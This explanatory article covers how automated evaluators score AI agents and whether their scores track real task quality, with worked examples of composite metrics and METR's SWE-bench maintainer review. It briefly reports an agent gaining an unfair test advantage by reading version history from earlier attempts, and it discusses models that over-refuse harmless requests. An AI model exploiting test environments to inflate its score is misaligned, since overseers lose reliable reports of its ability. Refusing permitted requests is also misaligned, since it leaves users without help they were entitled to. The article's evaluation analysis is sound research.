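# Automated performance evaluators for AI agents and whether their scores track real task quality

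## How a fixed-metric evaluator scores an agent

An automated performance evaluator is software that runs AI agents on a set of tasks, scores their work by metrics its designers chose in advance, and ranks the agents by those scores. An AI agent is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text and answers in text) together with the software that lets it act over many steps, such as opening files, running commands, querying databases, and sending messages. Companies that build or buy agents use evaluators to decide which version to release and which to drop. Researchers use them to compare systems from different developers, usually on a benchmark, which is a published set of tasks with a scoring rule. Both uses depend on the assumption that an agent with a higher score does better work, which a growing number of studies test.

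Early evaluations of language models typically consisted of checking a single answer to a single question. Agents are harder to test. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, points out that agents change their surroundings as they work, so an early mistake can spread through everything that follows.

### One coding task, start to finish

In the guide's example task, a website lets people log in with an empty password field, and the agent has to fix the fault. The evaluator copies the site's code into a clean, isolated computing environment and gives the agent a description of the problem. The agent works inside a harness (also called a scaffold), the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and context. The model proposes an action, such as opening the files that handle logins, and the harness carries it out and returns the result. This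 repeats until the agent stops, leaving a changed copy of the code. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

The grader is the part of the evaluator that then judges the attempt. For the login fault, it is a test suite of short programs that try to log in with an empty or missing password and check that the site refuses. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of real fault reports from popular Python projects, counts an attempt as a success only if the repair makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before. It gives no partial credit. The evaluator also stores a transcript of the rollout, the elapsed time, and the number of turns, tool calls and tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes).

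A test suite is fast, cheap to run and reproducible, but it can reject a valid solution that takes an unexpected form. Some evaluators therefore add a second language model that judges the work against a written rubric. This model handles open-ended work better, but its verdicts vary between runs, and someone has to calibrate them against the judgments of human experts.

An agent's behaviour varies between runs, so a well-designed evaluator runs each task several times. If the agent repairs a login fault in three out of four runs, it scores 0.75 for that task. The evaluator averages the task scores across the suite to get an overall score, such as 60%. It scores every other candidate the same way and ranks them. A selection rule then turns the ranking into a decision: release the top agent, keep the best ten for further work or, with self-improving agents, derive the next generation from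 the highest scorers.

The selection rule uses only the final score, so any fault in producing that score affects the decision. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research results. A researcher at the company then found that the grader marked "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Because the grader and harness changed together, the two scores do not show how much each contributed. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found an arguably worse fault in its own tasks. The instructions set a target score, but the grader required agents to exceed it, so models that ignored the instructions scored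 better than models that followed them. A developer who picked the top scorer on those tasks would have unknowingly selected against following instructions.

An average score hides faults like these, which are visible only in the results for individual tasks. For this reason, the position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing every response and every task score alongside the total.

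### Accuracy, adaptability and efficiency

Most evaluators report some form of accuracy, and many add a measure of adaptability or efficiency. None of the three words fixes a formula.

Accuracy is the share of tasks, or of task credit, that the grader counts as done. A designer can require the agent to pass every check or can give partial credit, for example to a support agent that identifies the customer's problem but fails to process the refund. If the agent attempts each task several times, the designer can also choose between pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. With a 75% success rate per attempt and three attempts, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 is about 42%. These figures assume the same 75% chance on every task. An agent that always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest would score 75% on both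 measures, and a business that needs predictable behaviour might much prefer that agent.

Adaptability is how well an agent copes with new or changed conditions, or learns from them, and its definitions vary even more. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, survey the metrics in use. One approach runs all tasks under normal conditions, then again after a change that should make no difference to a competent worker, such as reordered data fields or altered tool interfaces. The score is the second accuracy divided by the first, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 60% to 45% scores 0.75. An agent that solves 20% of tasks both times scores a perfect 1, so the ratio is a poor guide on its own. A stricter variant counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds under every version of it. Other authors in the survey use "adaptability" to mean whether an agent recognises that its first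 approach has failed and changes strategy.

Efficiency is the result obtained for the resources used, and the resource can be almost anything countable:

| Unit | A common calculation | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | Tokens read and tokens written, each times its price, averaged over tasks | Changes when a supplier changes its prices |
| Seconds | Completion time, often the value that a given share of runs stays under | Depends on servers and network as well as the agent |
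| Tokens | All tokens, plus a token equivalent for each tool call, divided by tasks completed | Models divide text into tokens differently |
| Actions | Minimum necessary actions divided by actions taken | Someone has to know the minimum |

The formulas come from work that Lassiter and Bent review. They can easily rank the same two agents differently. An agent that uses an expensive model may repair the login fault in a dozen actions and still cost more than one that needs fifty actions with a cheap model. The denominator also matters, because an agent that gives up quickly looks economical per attempt but may look wasteful per solved task. Any composite score built from such measures depends on all of these choices.

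### Why designers settle the metrics first

The most obvious reason to use an automated evaluator is speed. It can test an agent on thousands of tasks after every change to its code without involving real customers, whereas a trial on live users takes days or weeks to give a clear answer. In its January 2026 notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards institute NIST recommends the method particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that it cannot meet every evaluation objective.

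Fixed tasks and a fixed grader also let other people repeat the measurement and let a developer compare this month's agent with last month's. For agents, the comparison holds only if the test environment stays fixed too. In one of Anthropic's internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, excluded agents from its best-practice document partly because harness design and test environment configuration raise additional questions.

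The last reason to fix the metric beforehand is that it prevents the people who run the evaluation from choosing a benchmark to suit the results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics benchmark, while Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on a coding benchmark and by 2.7 on a multilingual school arithmetic benchmark. A developer who could choose the benchmark after seeing these results could declare either model the winner.

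A fixed metric does not entirely remove human judgment from scoring, because somebody has to correct errors in the grader. Anthropic says the CORE-Bench repairs were justified. But a developer who reads transcripts only when its own model does badly will tend to find the errors that lowered that model's score, so it is sensible to rerun every candidate on the repaired version.

### How precise a pass rate is

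Miller treats the tasks in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar tasks. The observed pass rate is then an estimate of the rate over the whole pool. If p is the pass rate, written as a fraction, and n the number of independent tasks, each attempted once, the standard error of the estimate is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose an agent passes 60% of 500 tasks. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or about 2.2 percentage points, so the usual 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either side) runs from 55.7% to 64.3%. A second agent passes 63% of the same tasks. If the two agents had faced separate random sets of tasks, the interval for the difference between their scores would run from about −3 to +9 points. Because they faced the same tasks, Miller recommends comparing them task by task, which cancels much of the noise from differences in task difficulty.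 With a correlation of 0.5 between the two agents' results, the interval narrows to roughly −1.3 to +7.3 points. That still includes zero, so the 500 tasks don't show that the second agent is better, even though it ranks first.

Extra rollouts reduce the uncertainty that comes from the agent's luck on a given task, but not the uncertainty that comes from which tasks were sampled. In a worked example where task difficulty is spread evenly, Miller shows that four rollouts per task halve the variance and that no number of rollouts can cut it by more than two thirds. Related tasks can also make the simple standard error too small. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the simple one. Coding tasks from a single project could well have the same problem.

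These intervals are less reliable for small suites. Anthropic suggests that developers start with 20 to 50 tasks, reasoning that early changes to an agent have large effects. With 40 tasks and a 60% pass rate, the interval extends about 15 percentage points either side. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the central limit theorem, the basis of these intervals, with fewer than a few hundred datapoints. In the extreme case where an agent passes all 30 tasks in a suite, the formula gives an implausible standard error of zero.

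### Reliability and validity

Reliability is agreement between repeated measurements of the same thing. An evaluator's designers can check it by running the same agent twice, or by having a second grader judge the same transcripts. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for this kind of analysis, the scores from two runs of a single model sometimes differ more than the published scores of two rival models.

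A score can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives the example of graders who agree perfectly about an agent's conversations with a badly simulated customer. Their agreement doesn't show how the agent would treat a real customer. Caban also cites an audit in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline-booking tasks. A do-nothing agent would presumably score 38% every time, so the result would look perfectly reliable.

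Construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure, is missing there. The idea comes from psychological testing, where a test has to stand in for a trait, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. Evidence for construct validity takes several forms.

Content validity is the degree to which a test covers the ability it is meant to measure. Caban's example is a benchmark of "agentic tool use" that counts only successful calls to outside software, because those are easy to score. An agent could score well on it while regularly choosing the wrong tool.

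Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same quality. Agents that rank high on one software repair benchmark should also rank high on another built by different people from different projects. Discriminant validity requires scores to agree less with measures of other qualities. If an evaluator reports adaptability separately from accuracy, but its adaptability ranking matches the accuracy ranking as closely as it matches other tests of adaptability, the separate score probably adds no information.

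Criterion validity is how well a score agrees with an outside standard. For coding agents, one could show the project's maintainers the patches that passed the tests and count how many they would accept. For customer-service agents, one could check whether agents that scored higher went on to resolve more real complaints.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested convergent and discriminant validity. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, excluded eight with unusable rankings, and correlated the rest. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with one another. In a joint regression, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks more strongly (coefficient 0.275) than a shared concept did (0.138). Rankings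 on one widely reported test of social bias followed reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. The test includes questions such as which of two gym-goers is strong when the text does not say, which a model can fail through prejudice or careless reading. All the tasks were single questions, so the results extend to agents only by analogy, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate out a general ability that may raise a model's scores on every benchmark. Still, the results give a reason to doubt that two differently named metrics measure different things until somebody has checked.

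A metric can also become less valid over time. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes how something like this can happen even when no one acts in bad faith. When many groups try to improve on one popular benchmark, the techniques that survive are the ones that suit it, and the field gradually overfits to it.

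### What 445 benchmarks report about their own validity

Bean and colleagues examined how often developers of language model benchmarks address validity. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then screened the titles and abstracts, which left 522. Finally, 29 experts read those articles and kept 445. For each benchmark, a reviewer answered a standard set of questions about the concept, tasks, metric and claims.

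Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were of contested concepts such as "harmlessness". These percentages imply that about 59% of the benchmarks lacked an agreed definition, though the raw counts in the appendix give about 55%. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) presented evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

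The figure for evidence is, if anything, too high, because the reviewers also counted cases where authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The coding required judgment, though, and when two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 articles, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and everything after 2024.

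An article without a validity argument may still describe a sound test, so *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of the politics of AI evaluation, goes further than the evidence when it draws on the review to call many benchmarks "largely useless". Bean and colleagues worked through one popular set of school mathematics problems and judged it generally valid for school mathematics, with reservations about any wider claim to measure reasoning. The audit that Caban cites is more direct evidence about agents. It covered ten popular agent benchmarks and found flawed tasks in seven of them and flawed grading of outcomes in seven.

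## Combining accuracy, adaptability and efficiency into one ranking

An evaluator that reports accuracy, adaptability and efficiency separately can easily produce three different rankings. To combine them into one, its designer must decide how much of one metric makes up for a shortfall in another. The simplest method is a weighted sum, which puts every metric on a common scale, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results. An example with three invented agents shows how much the winner depends on the choice of scale and weights.

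| Agent | Accuracy | Adaptability | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.30 | $4.00 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.60 | $2.00 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.50 | $0.25 |

### Adding the three metrics

Accuracy and adaptability already run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Cost is in dollars and lower is better, so the designer has to convert it. Min-max rescaling gives the cheapest agent 1, the most expensive agent 0, and the rest a place in between:

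efficiency = (highest cost − agent's cost) / (highest cost − lowest cost)

For B this is (4 − 2)/(4 − 0.25), or 0.533. A gets 0 and C gets 1. With weights of one third each, the composite scores are 0.367 for A, 0.611 for B and 0.683 for C, so C ranks first even though it fails 45% of its tasks.

A designer who cares mostly about correct work might give accuracy a weight of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each. The scores for A, B and C become 0.735, 0.687 and 0.570, which reverses the order. If adaptability and efficiency split the remaining weight equally, A leads when accuracy's weight is above about 0.81, B leads between 0.55 and 0.81, and C leads below 0.55. More test runs would not help to choose among these weightings, because the choice depends on how much of one quality somebody is willing to give up for another.

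Equal weights also involve that judgement, because they set an exchange rate between the metrics. The efficiency scale here covers $3.75, so saving $1 per task counts as much as gaining 26.7 percentage points of accuracy. Few buyers would agree to that rate if they were told it. The rate also depends on which metrics the designer rescales. If the designer rescales accuracy and adaptability the same way as cost, with the best agent at 1 and the worst at 0, equal weights put B first, with 0.711 to C's 0.556.

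### A bad agent that changes the winner

Suppose we add a fourth agent, D, with an accuracy of 0.40, an adaptability of 0.20 and a cost of $16 per task. D is worse than the other three on every metric, but including it widens the cost range from $3.75 to $15.75. This raises A's efficiency from 0 to 0.762 and B's from 0.533 to 0.889, while C's stays at 1. With equal weights, B now leads C by 0.730 to 0.683.

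This is a rank reversal, in which two agents swap places although neither has changed. B's combined score for accuracy and adaptability is 0.25 higher than C's. C's lead on efficiency is $1.75 divided by the cost range, which is more than 0.25 only while the range is below $7. Any new entrant that costs more than $7.25 per task therefore puts B ahead of C, however badly the entrant performs. The reversal can also happen with unequal weights. If every possible set of three weights is equally likely, C wins in 62% of cases before D enters, B in 34% and A in 4%. After D enters, B wins in 67%, C in 22% and A in 11%.

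A designer can prevent this by fixing the cost range in advance, but the chosen range then implicitly sets how much weight cost gets. A range of $0 to $5 puts C first (0.667 to B's 0.633), and a range of $0 to $10 puts B first (0.700 to C's 0.675). Taking the logarithm of cost before rescaling keeps C in the lead with or without D. But a cut from $16 to $8 then raises the score only as much as a cut from $0.50 to $0.25, even though the $8 saving matters more to most budgets.

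Replacing the values with ranks doesn't solve the problem either. If the best of the three agents on each metric gets 3 points, the second gets 2 and the last gets 1, B wins with 7 points to C's 6 and A's 5. Suppose C's developer then enters two more versions of C, both slightly worse than the original on every metric. With five agents and 5 points for first place, C beats B by 12 to 11. C gains six points because both new versions rank below it on all three metrics, while B gains only four because they rank above it on cost.

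A weighted sum also lets a low price make up for wrong answers, regardless of which other agents are in the ranking. Caban's do-nothing agents passed 38% of one benchmark's airline tasks. If such an agent costs nothing to run and scores the same after a change in conditions, it gets 1 for efficiency and 1 on the ratio measure of adaptability. Its equal-weight score would be 0.793, well ahead of A, B and C.

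### Geometric means, thresholds and the Pareto frontier

The geometric mean of three values is the cube root of their product. A value near zero pulls it down sharply, so an agent can't easily offset a very bad result with two good ones. For the original three agents it gives A 0, B 0.607 and C 0.650. A solves the most tasks but scores 0 because min-max rescaling gives the most expensive agent a zero for efficiency. When D is added, A rises to 0.568 and B rises to 0.720, overtaking C, which stays at 0.650. Min-max rescaling causes this reversal, as it did before.

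If efficiency is instead defined as a reference price divided by the agent's cost, changing the reference price multiplies every agent's product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. However, this formula rewards low cost far more. C costs an eighth as much as B, so it would still beat B even if C's accuracy fell to 0.11.

With minimum thresholds, the designer instead sets a floor, such as an accuracy of 0.60, and picks the cheapest agent that reaches it. That agent is B, with or without D. A low price can no longer compensate for too many wrong answers, but the rule ignores how far an agent exceeds the floor. The designer also still has to choose the floor, and that choice affects the result, since 0.50 would select C and 0.75 would select A. With an accuracy floor of 0.75 and an adaptability floor of 0.50, no agent qualifies. When an agent scores close to a floor, measurement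 error could decide whether it qualifies.

An agent is on the Pareto frontier unless another agent is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. A is the most accurate, B the most adaptable and C the most efficient, so all three are on the frontier, but D is not. The frontier needs no weights and no common scale, and adding an agent that falls off the frontier doesn't change which agents are on it. It also keeps compromise candidates that no weighted sum would rank first. B would be one if its accuracy were 0.65 and only accuracy and efficiency counted.

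The frontier does not identify a single best agent. It also becomes less selective as the designer adds metrics, because an agent can stay on it by being best at just one. The do-nothing agent, for example, would qualify because it is free.

| Rule | First among A, B and C | First once D enters | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum, min-max cost | C | B | Low price offsets wrong answers |
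| Geometric mean, min-max cost | C | B | Most expensive agent always scores 0 |
| Cheapest with accuracy of at least 0.60 | B | B | Small errors matter near the floor |
| Pareto frontier | A, B and C tie | A, B and C tie | Leaves the choice open |

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that a later section covers, has its own formula for combining success with efficiency.

### When the parts of a composite should agree

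Whether metrics should be added together depends on how they relate to what the total is supposed to measure. Measurement theorists use this relationship to distinguish reflective composites from formative ones.

In a reflective composite, one underlying trait produces all the parts. For example, a person who is good at arithmetic should do well on each of three arithmetic tests, and averaging the results cancels some of the luck in each. The parts should correlate, and dropping one should make the total noisier without changing its meaning. Such a composite needs evidence of convergent and discriminant validity.

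In a formative composite, the parts define the total. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up ratings of five signs. Leaving out one sign, such as breathing, would make it a different score. The parts of a formative composite need not correlate, so correlations among them can't validate it. Its designer has to show that the parts cover what matters and defend the weights. Ideally the designer also shows that the total predicts an outcome people care about, which for an agent could be how satisfied its buyers are six months later.

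A sum of accuracy, adaptability and efficiency is formative, meaning that its parts define the total and need not reflect a single underlying trait. The accuracy ranking in the example is exactly the reverse of the efficiency ranking, but this disagreement is not a flaw in the sum. The total depends on the chosen weights and does not measure a general "agent quality" that exists apart from them.

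In the review by Bean and colleagues, 61.2% of the articles defined what they measured as a composite and 36.5% as a single whole. One example is a benchmark that divides "agentic capabilities" into recognising what the user intends, alignment, and producing structured output. Bean and colleagues advise designers to measure such components separately, but accept that combining several measures of the same concept, the reflective case, can help when none of them is adequate alone.

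### Testing for a common trait across 56 benchmarks

Desai and colleagues tested whether 56 benchmarks behave like reflective measures. Besides comparing rankings, they looked at individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they recorded which language models answered which questions correctly, hid a fifth of the results, and predicted the hidden results with two versions of a statistical model. In both versions, success depends on the language model's ability and the question's difficulty. One version gave each language model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each.

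The predictions were scored by AUC, the chance that a prediction method rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. If a separate ability for each benchmark predicts no better than one shared ability, the two benchmarks may well measure the same thing. Separate abilities improved AUC by only 0.012 on average for pairs of capability benchmarks with the same label, such as two reasoning tests, and by 0.011 for pairs that matched a reasoning test with a knowledge test. A composite that averages reasoning and knowledge scores is therefore defensible as a rough measure of general ability.

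Safety benchmarks were less consistent with one another. The gain was 0.032 for pairs with the same safety label, and rankings on tests of refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection often had correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues suggest that safety may consist of several different things, so they don't take this as evidence that the tests are bad.

The largest gain, 0.062, came from pairing tests of whether models refuse harmful requests with tests of whether they answer harmless ones. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Buyers need to know which one a model does badly on, but an equal-weight average would hide this, since a model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing would both score 0.5.

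The influence of scoring format also showed up in the rankings, and it was even stronger when Desai and colleagues split the formats into two groups, grading by a language model and everything else. The coefficient for a shared format rose to 0.526, and a shared concept no longer helped (−0.058). A composite of tests that all use a judging model could therefore look coherent partly because the same kind of judge marked them all.

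The main results held for both the 27 models from before October 2024 and the 26 later ones. But the models with published sizes ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Across a range that wide, large models probably beat small ones on almost everything, so correlations could well be weaker among the few closely matched models a buyer would seriously consider.

### A composite that steers a search

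Feng, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT for Science*, used weighted scores to guide an automated search for better gravitational-wave detectors. In the first stage, language models write and revise programs that choose one starting design out of 64 older ones. A fixed numerical optimiser then improves the chosen design in a physics simulator. The evaluator tests each program on eight detector layouts and averages the results:

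| Component | Weight | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.60 | A lower final loss, relative to a reference for that layout |
| Selection speed | 0.20 | Less time spent choosing the starting design |
| Improvement | 0.10 | A larger gain over the starting design's own loss |
| Stability | 0.10 | Consistent quality across the eight layouts |

The loss compares the detector's sensitivity with a reference curve and adds penalties for exceeding power limits. Each layout has its own reference loss for the quality component, so a very bad program can't stretch that scale and change the order of the other programs, as D did. A program that crashes on a layout or exceeds its time budget gets zero for that layout, so this weighted sum also contains a threshold.

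The nominal weights still don't fully describe the trade-offs. Selection and optimisation share a 7,200-second time limit, so a program that chooses quickly leaves the optimiser more time to reduce the loss. Speed therefore counts once as its own component and often again through quality. The improvement component also favours poor starting points, because if two programs reach the same final loss, the one that started from a worse design gets more credit. The language models are instructed not to mistake a large gain from a poor start for a good choice. The improvement component has a weight of 0.10, so the effect is probably small.

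A second composite score rates the optimiser programs that the language models write in the next stage. Quality has a weight of 0.70, and three other components have weights of 0.10 each. The paper's main text lists physical feasibility as one of those three. The instructions to the language models list stability instead, and give a score of zero to any run without a feasible design.

Feng and colleagues use the composites only during the search and report their results in the original loss. The weights affect which programs the search keeps, but they can't inflate the reported result. On eight final test layouts, the team's system reached a mean loss of 0.204, compared with 0.452 for the best standard optimiser and 0.540 for the best rival system that evolves programs. The ablations, which remove parts of the system one at a time, don't vary the weights, so they don't show whether the composite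 worked better than selecting for low loss alone. The evidence comes from a single preprint about one kind of design problem.

### A public index that keeps changing

The *Intelligence Index* from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, ranks language models on a set of tasks, many of which the models perform as agents. Version 5.0.1 of the index, from November 2026, is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The categories are knowledge work, coding, science and general, and each counts for a quarter of the score.

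The largest knowledge-work test, AA-Briefcase, produces an Elo rating, as used in chess, because much of its grading compares two models' work on the same task. To combine this rating with other scores, Artificial Analysis converts it with a fixed formula, (Elo − 500)/2000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. It also freezes a model's rating when the model joins the index, so later entrants can't change it. The test has a weight of 15%, so a lead of 200 Elo points adds 1.5 points to the index. A narrower Elo range in the formula would make the same lead add more points, just as the choice of price range did for agents B and C.

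Some of the tests use strict rules instead of averaging. AutomationBench-AA, a set of office tasks spread over several business applications, gives partial credit for completed objectives but zero if the agent breaks any of the task's prohibitions. Artificial Analysis reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% under that rule but completed every objective without a violation in only 41.6% of tasks. The index uses the 68.5% figure. GDP.pdf, which tests reading of long professional documents, is stricter and credits only answers that meet every criterion. GPT-6 Astra led that test with 33.2%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

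Over the course of 2026, Artificial Analysis changed the contents and the weights several times:

| Version | Month | Main changes | Weight of coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | Three older tests out; three new ones in, covering office work, factual knowledge and physics | 25% |
| 4.1 | June | More weight on agent tasks; harder terminal and customer-service tests | 24% |
| 4.1.1 | August | New grading models | 24% |
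| 4.2 | September | AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf in; a science question set out | 20% |
| 4.3 | September | AutomationBench-AA in; harder terminal tasks | 20% |
| 5.0 | October | New coding and science tests in; four tests out | 25% |

One good reason for such changes, according to VentureBeat, is that leading models had become so good at the older tests that the results no longer separated them. Artificial Analysis also wanted more tests with private questions, which developers cannot train on. But scores from before and after a revision cannot be compared. The top score fell from 73 to 50 after the January revision. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 on 6 August and 51 in the September version. A reader who missed the version change could easily think the model had become worse.

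A revision can also change the order of the models. In mid-August, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 led OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna by 53 to 52. On version 4.3, in September, DeepSeek's model scored 36 and OpenAI's scored 38, so the new mixture of tests suited DeepSeek's model less. But a lead of one or two points may not mean much. One test in the current science category has only 70 tasks and makes up 15% of the index. For a model that passes half of them, the standard error from that test alone is about 0.9 index points with one attempt per task, and somewhat less with the three attempts that Artificial Analysis makes.

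The total can also combine very uneven results. Raschka's breakdown of version 5.0 lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 overall, with category scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. The overall score is therefore a poor guide both for a company that needs help with reports and for one that needs help with physics.

### The buyer who has to pick one agent

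The best argument for a single number is that a buyer can usually deploy only one agent for a job. If three agents are on the Pareto frontier, the buyer still has to choose among them, which means weighing the metrics anyway. A manager who picks B over C has decided that 15 more correct answers per 100 tasks, plus better adaptability, are worth an extra $175. Writing the weights down beforehand is arguably more honest than inferring them from the choice afterwards. A published formula also makes it harder for a vendor to advertise only the metric on which its agent leads. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its index may not fit every use, but is confident that no existing metric gives a more useful overall comparison of language models.

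The argument shows that each buyer needs some way to reach a decision, but not that all buyers need the same one. A firm that checks drug interactions might reasonably give accuracy a weight of 0.9 and choose A, while a firm that sorts old newsletters could use equal weights and choose C. If the first firm followed a published ranking with equal weights, it would also choose C, which makes the most mistakes of the three. Each firm could calculate its own combined score if the evaluator published the separate metrics. A buyer who knows what a mistake costs may find it easier to price errors in dollars than to choose weights (see the section on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard).

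In the September results from Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on the index, so a buyer could not choose between them by that score alone. Artificial Analysis plots cost separately from the index, and an average task cost $3.26 with Astra and $7.63 with Fable. Astra did better on terminal work and office automation, while Fable did better on AA-Briefcase's long business projects and on a scientific coding test. A buyer with long business projects might well pay the higher price, but most others probably would not.

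The same release placed Fable on the Pareto frontier of score against cost, although Astra had the same rounded score at less than half the cost. Fable's unrounded score was presumably a fraction of a point higher. On a frontier drawn from exact scores, even that difference counts as a real advantage, so a buyer would do better to ignore differences smaller than the measurement error.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the gap between top models is shrinking and competition is moving towards cost, reliability and usefulness in practice. If so, a composite of capability tests alone will decide fewer purchases among the leading models. It is still useful for cutting a list of fifty models to five, because sensible weights are unlikely to erase a 20-point gap. For the final choice, buyers can remove the agents that fail a minimum standard and then vary the weights within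 a range they consider reasonable. Among the original three agents, B ranks first for any buyer who gives accuracy a weight between 0.6 and 0.8 and splits the rest equally.

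## SWE-bench Verified and the code that maintainers would accept

An agent's score on SWE-bench Verified is the share of the 500 tasks it solves, so nobody has to choose weights. The difficulty is that a test suite determines whether each task counts as solved, whereas in the projects that supplied the tasks, maintainers (the developers responsible for the code) decide whether to accept a change. The score would have good criterion validity if the maintainers' decisions agreed with the test results. In 2026, METR compared the two and found a large gap. Several audits also found faults in the tests.

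### From a repository issue to a pass or a fail

The tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers store code and discuss changes to it. A user describes a fault in an issue, a developer proposes a fix in a pull request, and a maintainer reviews the fix and merges it into the project if satisfied. According to *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), the benchmark's builders kept pull requests that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed at least one test file. At least one test also had to fail before the change and pass after it. Software engineers then removed tasks with vague issues or overly restrictive tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three experts independently checked each of 1,699 tasks, and that the 500 that survived became SWE-bench Verified.

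The agent receives the issue text and the project's code from before the fix, but not the tests. When the agent stops, the evaluator applies the agent's patch (its changes to the code) and runs the hidden tests. The task counts as solved only if the patched code passes both the tests that failed on the faulty code and those that already passed.

These tests check what the code does on particular inputs, not whether the patch is readable, follows the project's conventions or leaves unrelated code alone. The agent also gets no credit for writing its own tests, which many projects expect from a contributor. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, found that such omissions are common. They collected nine coding benchmarks from the reports on three recent models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Of the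 eight with enough documentation to analyse, five report only a pass rate. The researchers argue that a pass rate may be good evidence that an agent can implement a change but does not establish that it can design software, review code or maintain a system.

SWE-bench tasks also can't show whether an agent will leave correct code alone, because every task contains a bug. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) applied the original fix before the agent started but still gave the agent the old bug report. The four models tested edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of runs.

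### Four maintainers review 296 patches

In March, METR (2026) published a study comparing test results directly with maintainers' decisions. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The agents used five models, four from Anthropic and one from OpenAI (GPT-5). Of the patches, 265 had passed the tests, and the other 31 had failed and were included as a check.

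The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and accepted each one or requested changes, giving their main reason. They knew that people had written some of the patches but not which ones. METR does not claim this blinding was complete. A maintainer might recognise a fix that the project had merged years earlier, or guess from its style that a model had written it. The automatic checks that usually run on a pull request did not work on such old versions of the code, so METR told the reviewers that the patches had passed a test-based grader. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

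Because maintainers' decisions vary, METR also included 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so an agent with an acceptance rate of 34% would score 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the test pass rate was on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while the maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR summarizes this by saying that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass. The implied share is about four in ten after the adjustment and six in ten before it.

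The adjustment depends on only 47 reviews. The usual 95% confidence interval for a rate of 68% would run from about 55% to 81%, and METR's standard error does not include this uncertainty. At those two extremes, the adjusted gap would be about 16 or 30 points, so a gap remains, but its size is less certain than METR's figures suggest. The gap also remained when METR used a more lenient standard, counting any patch that a reviewer judged more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard, while the agents' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

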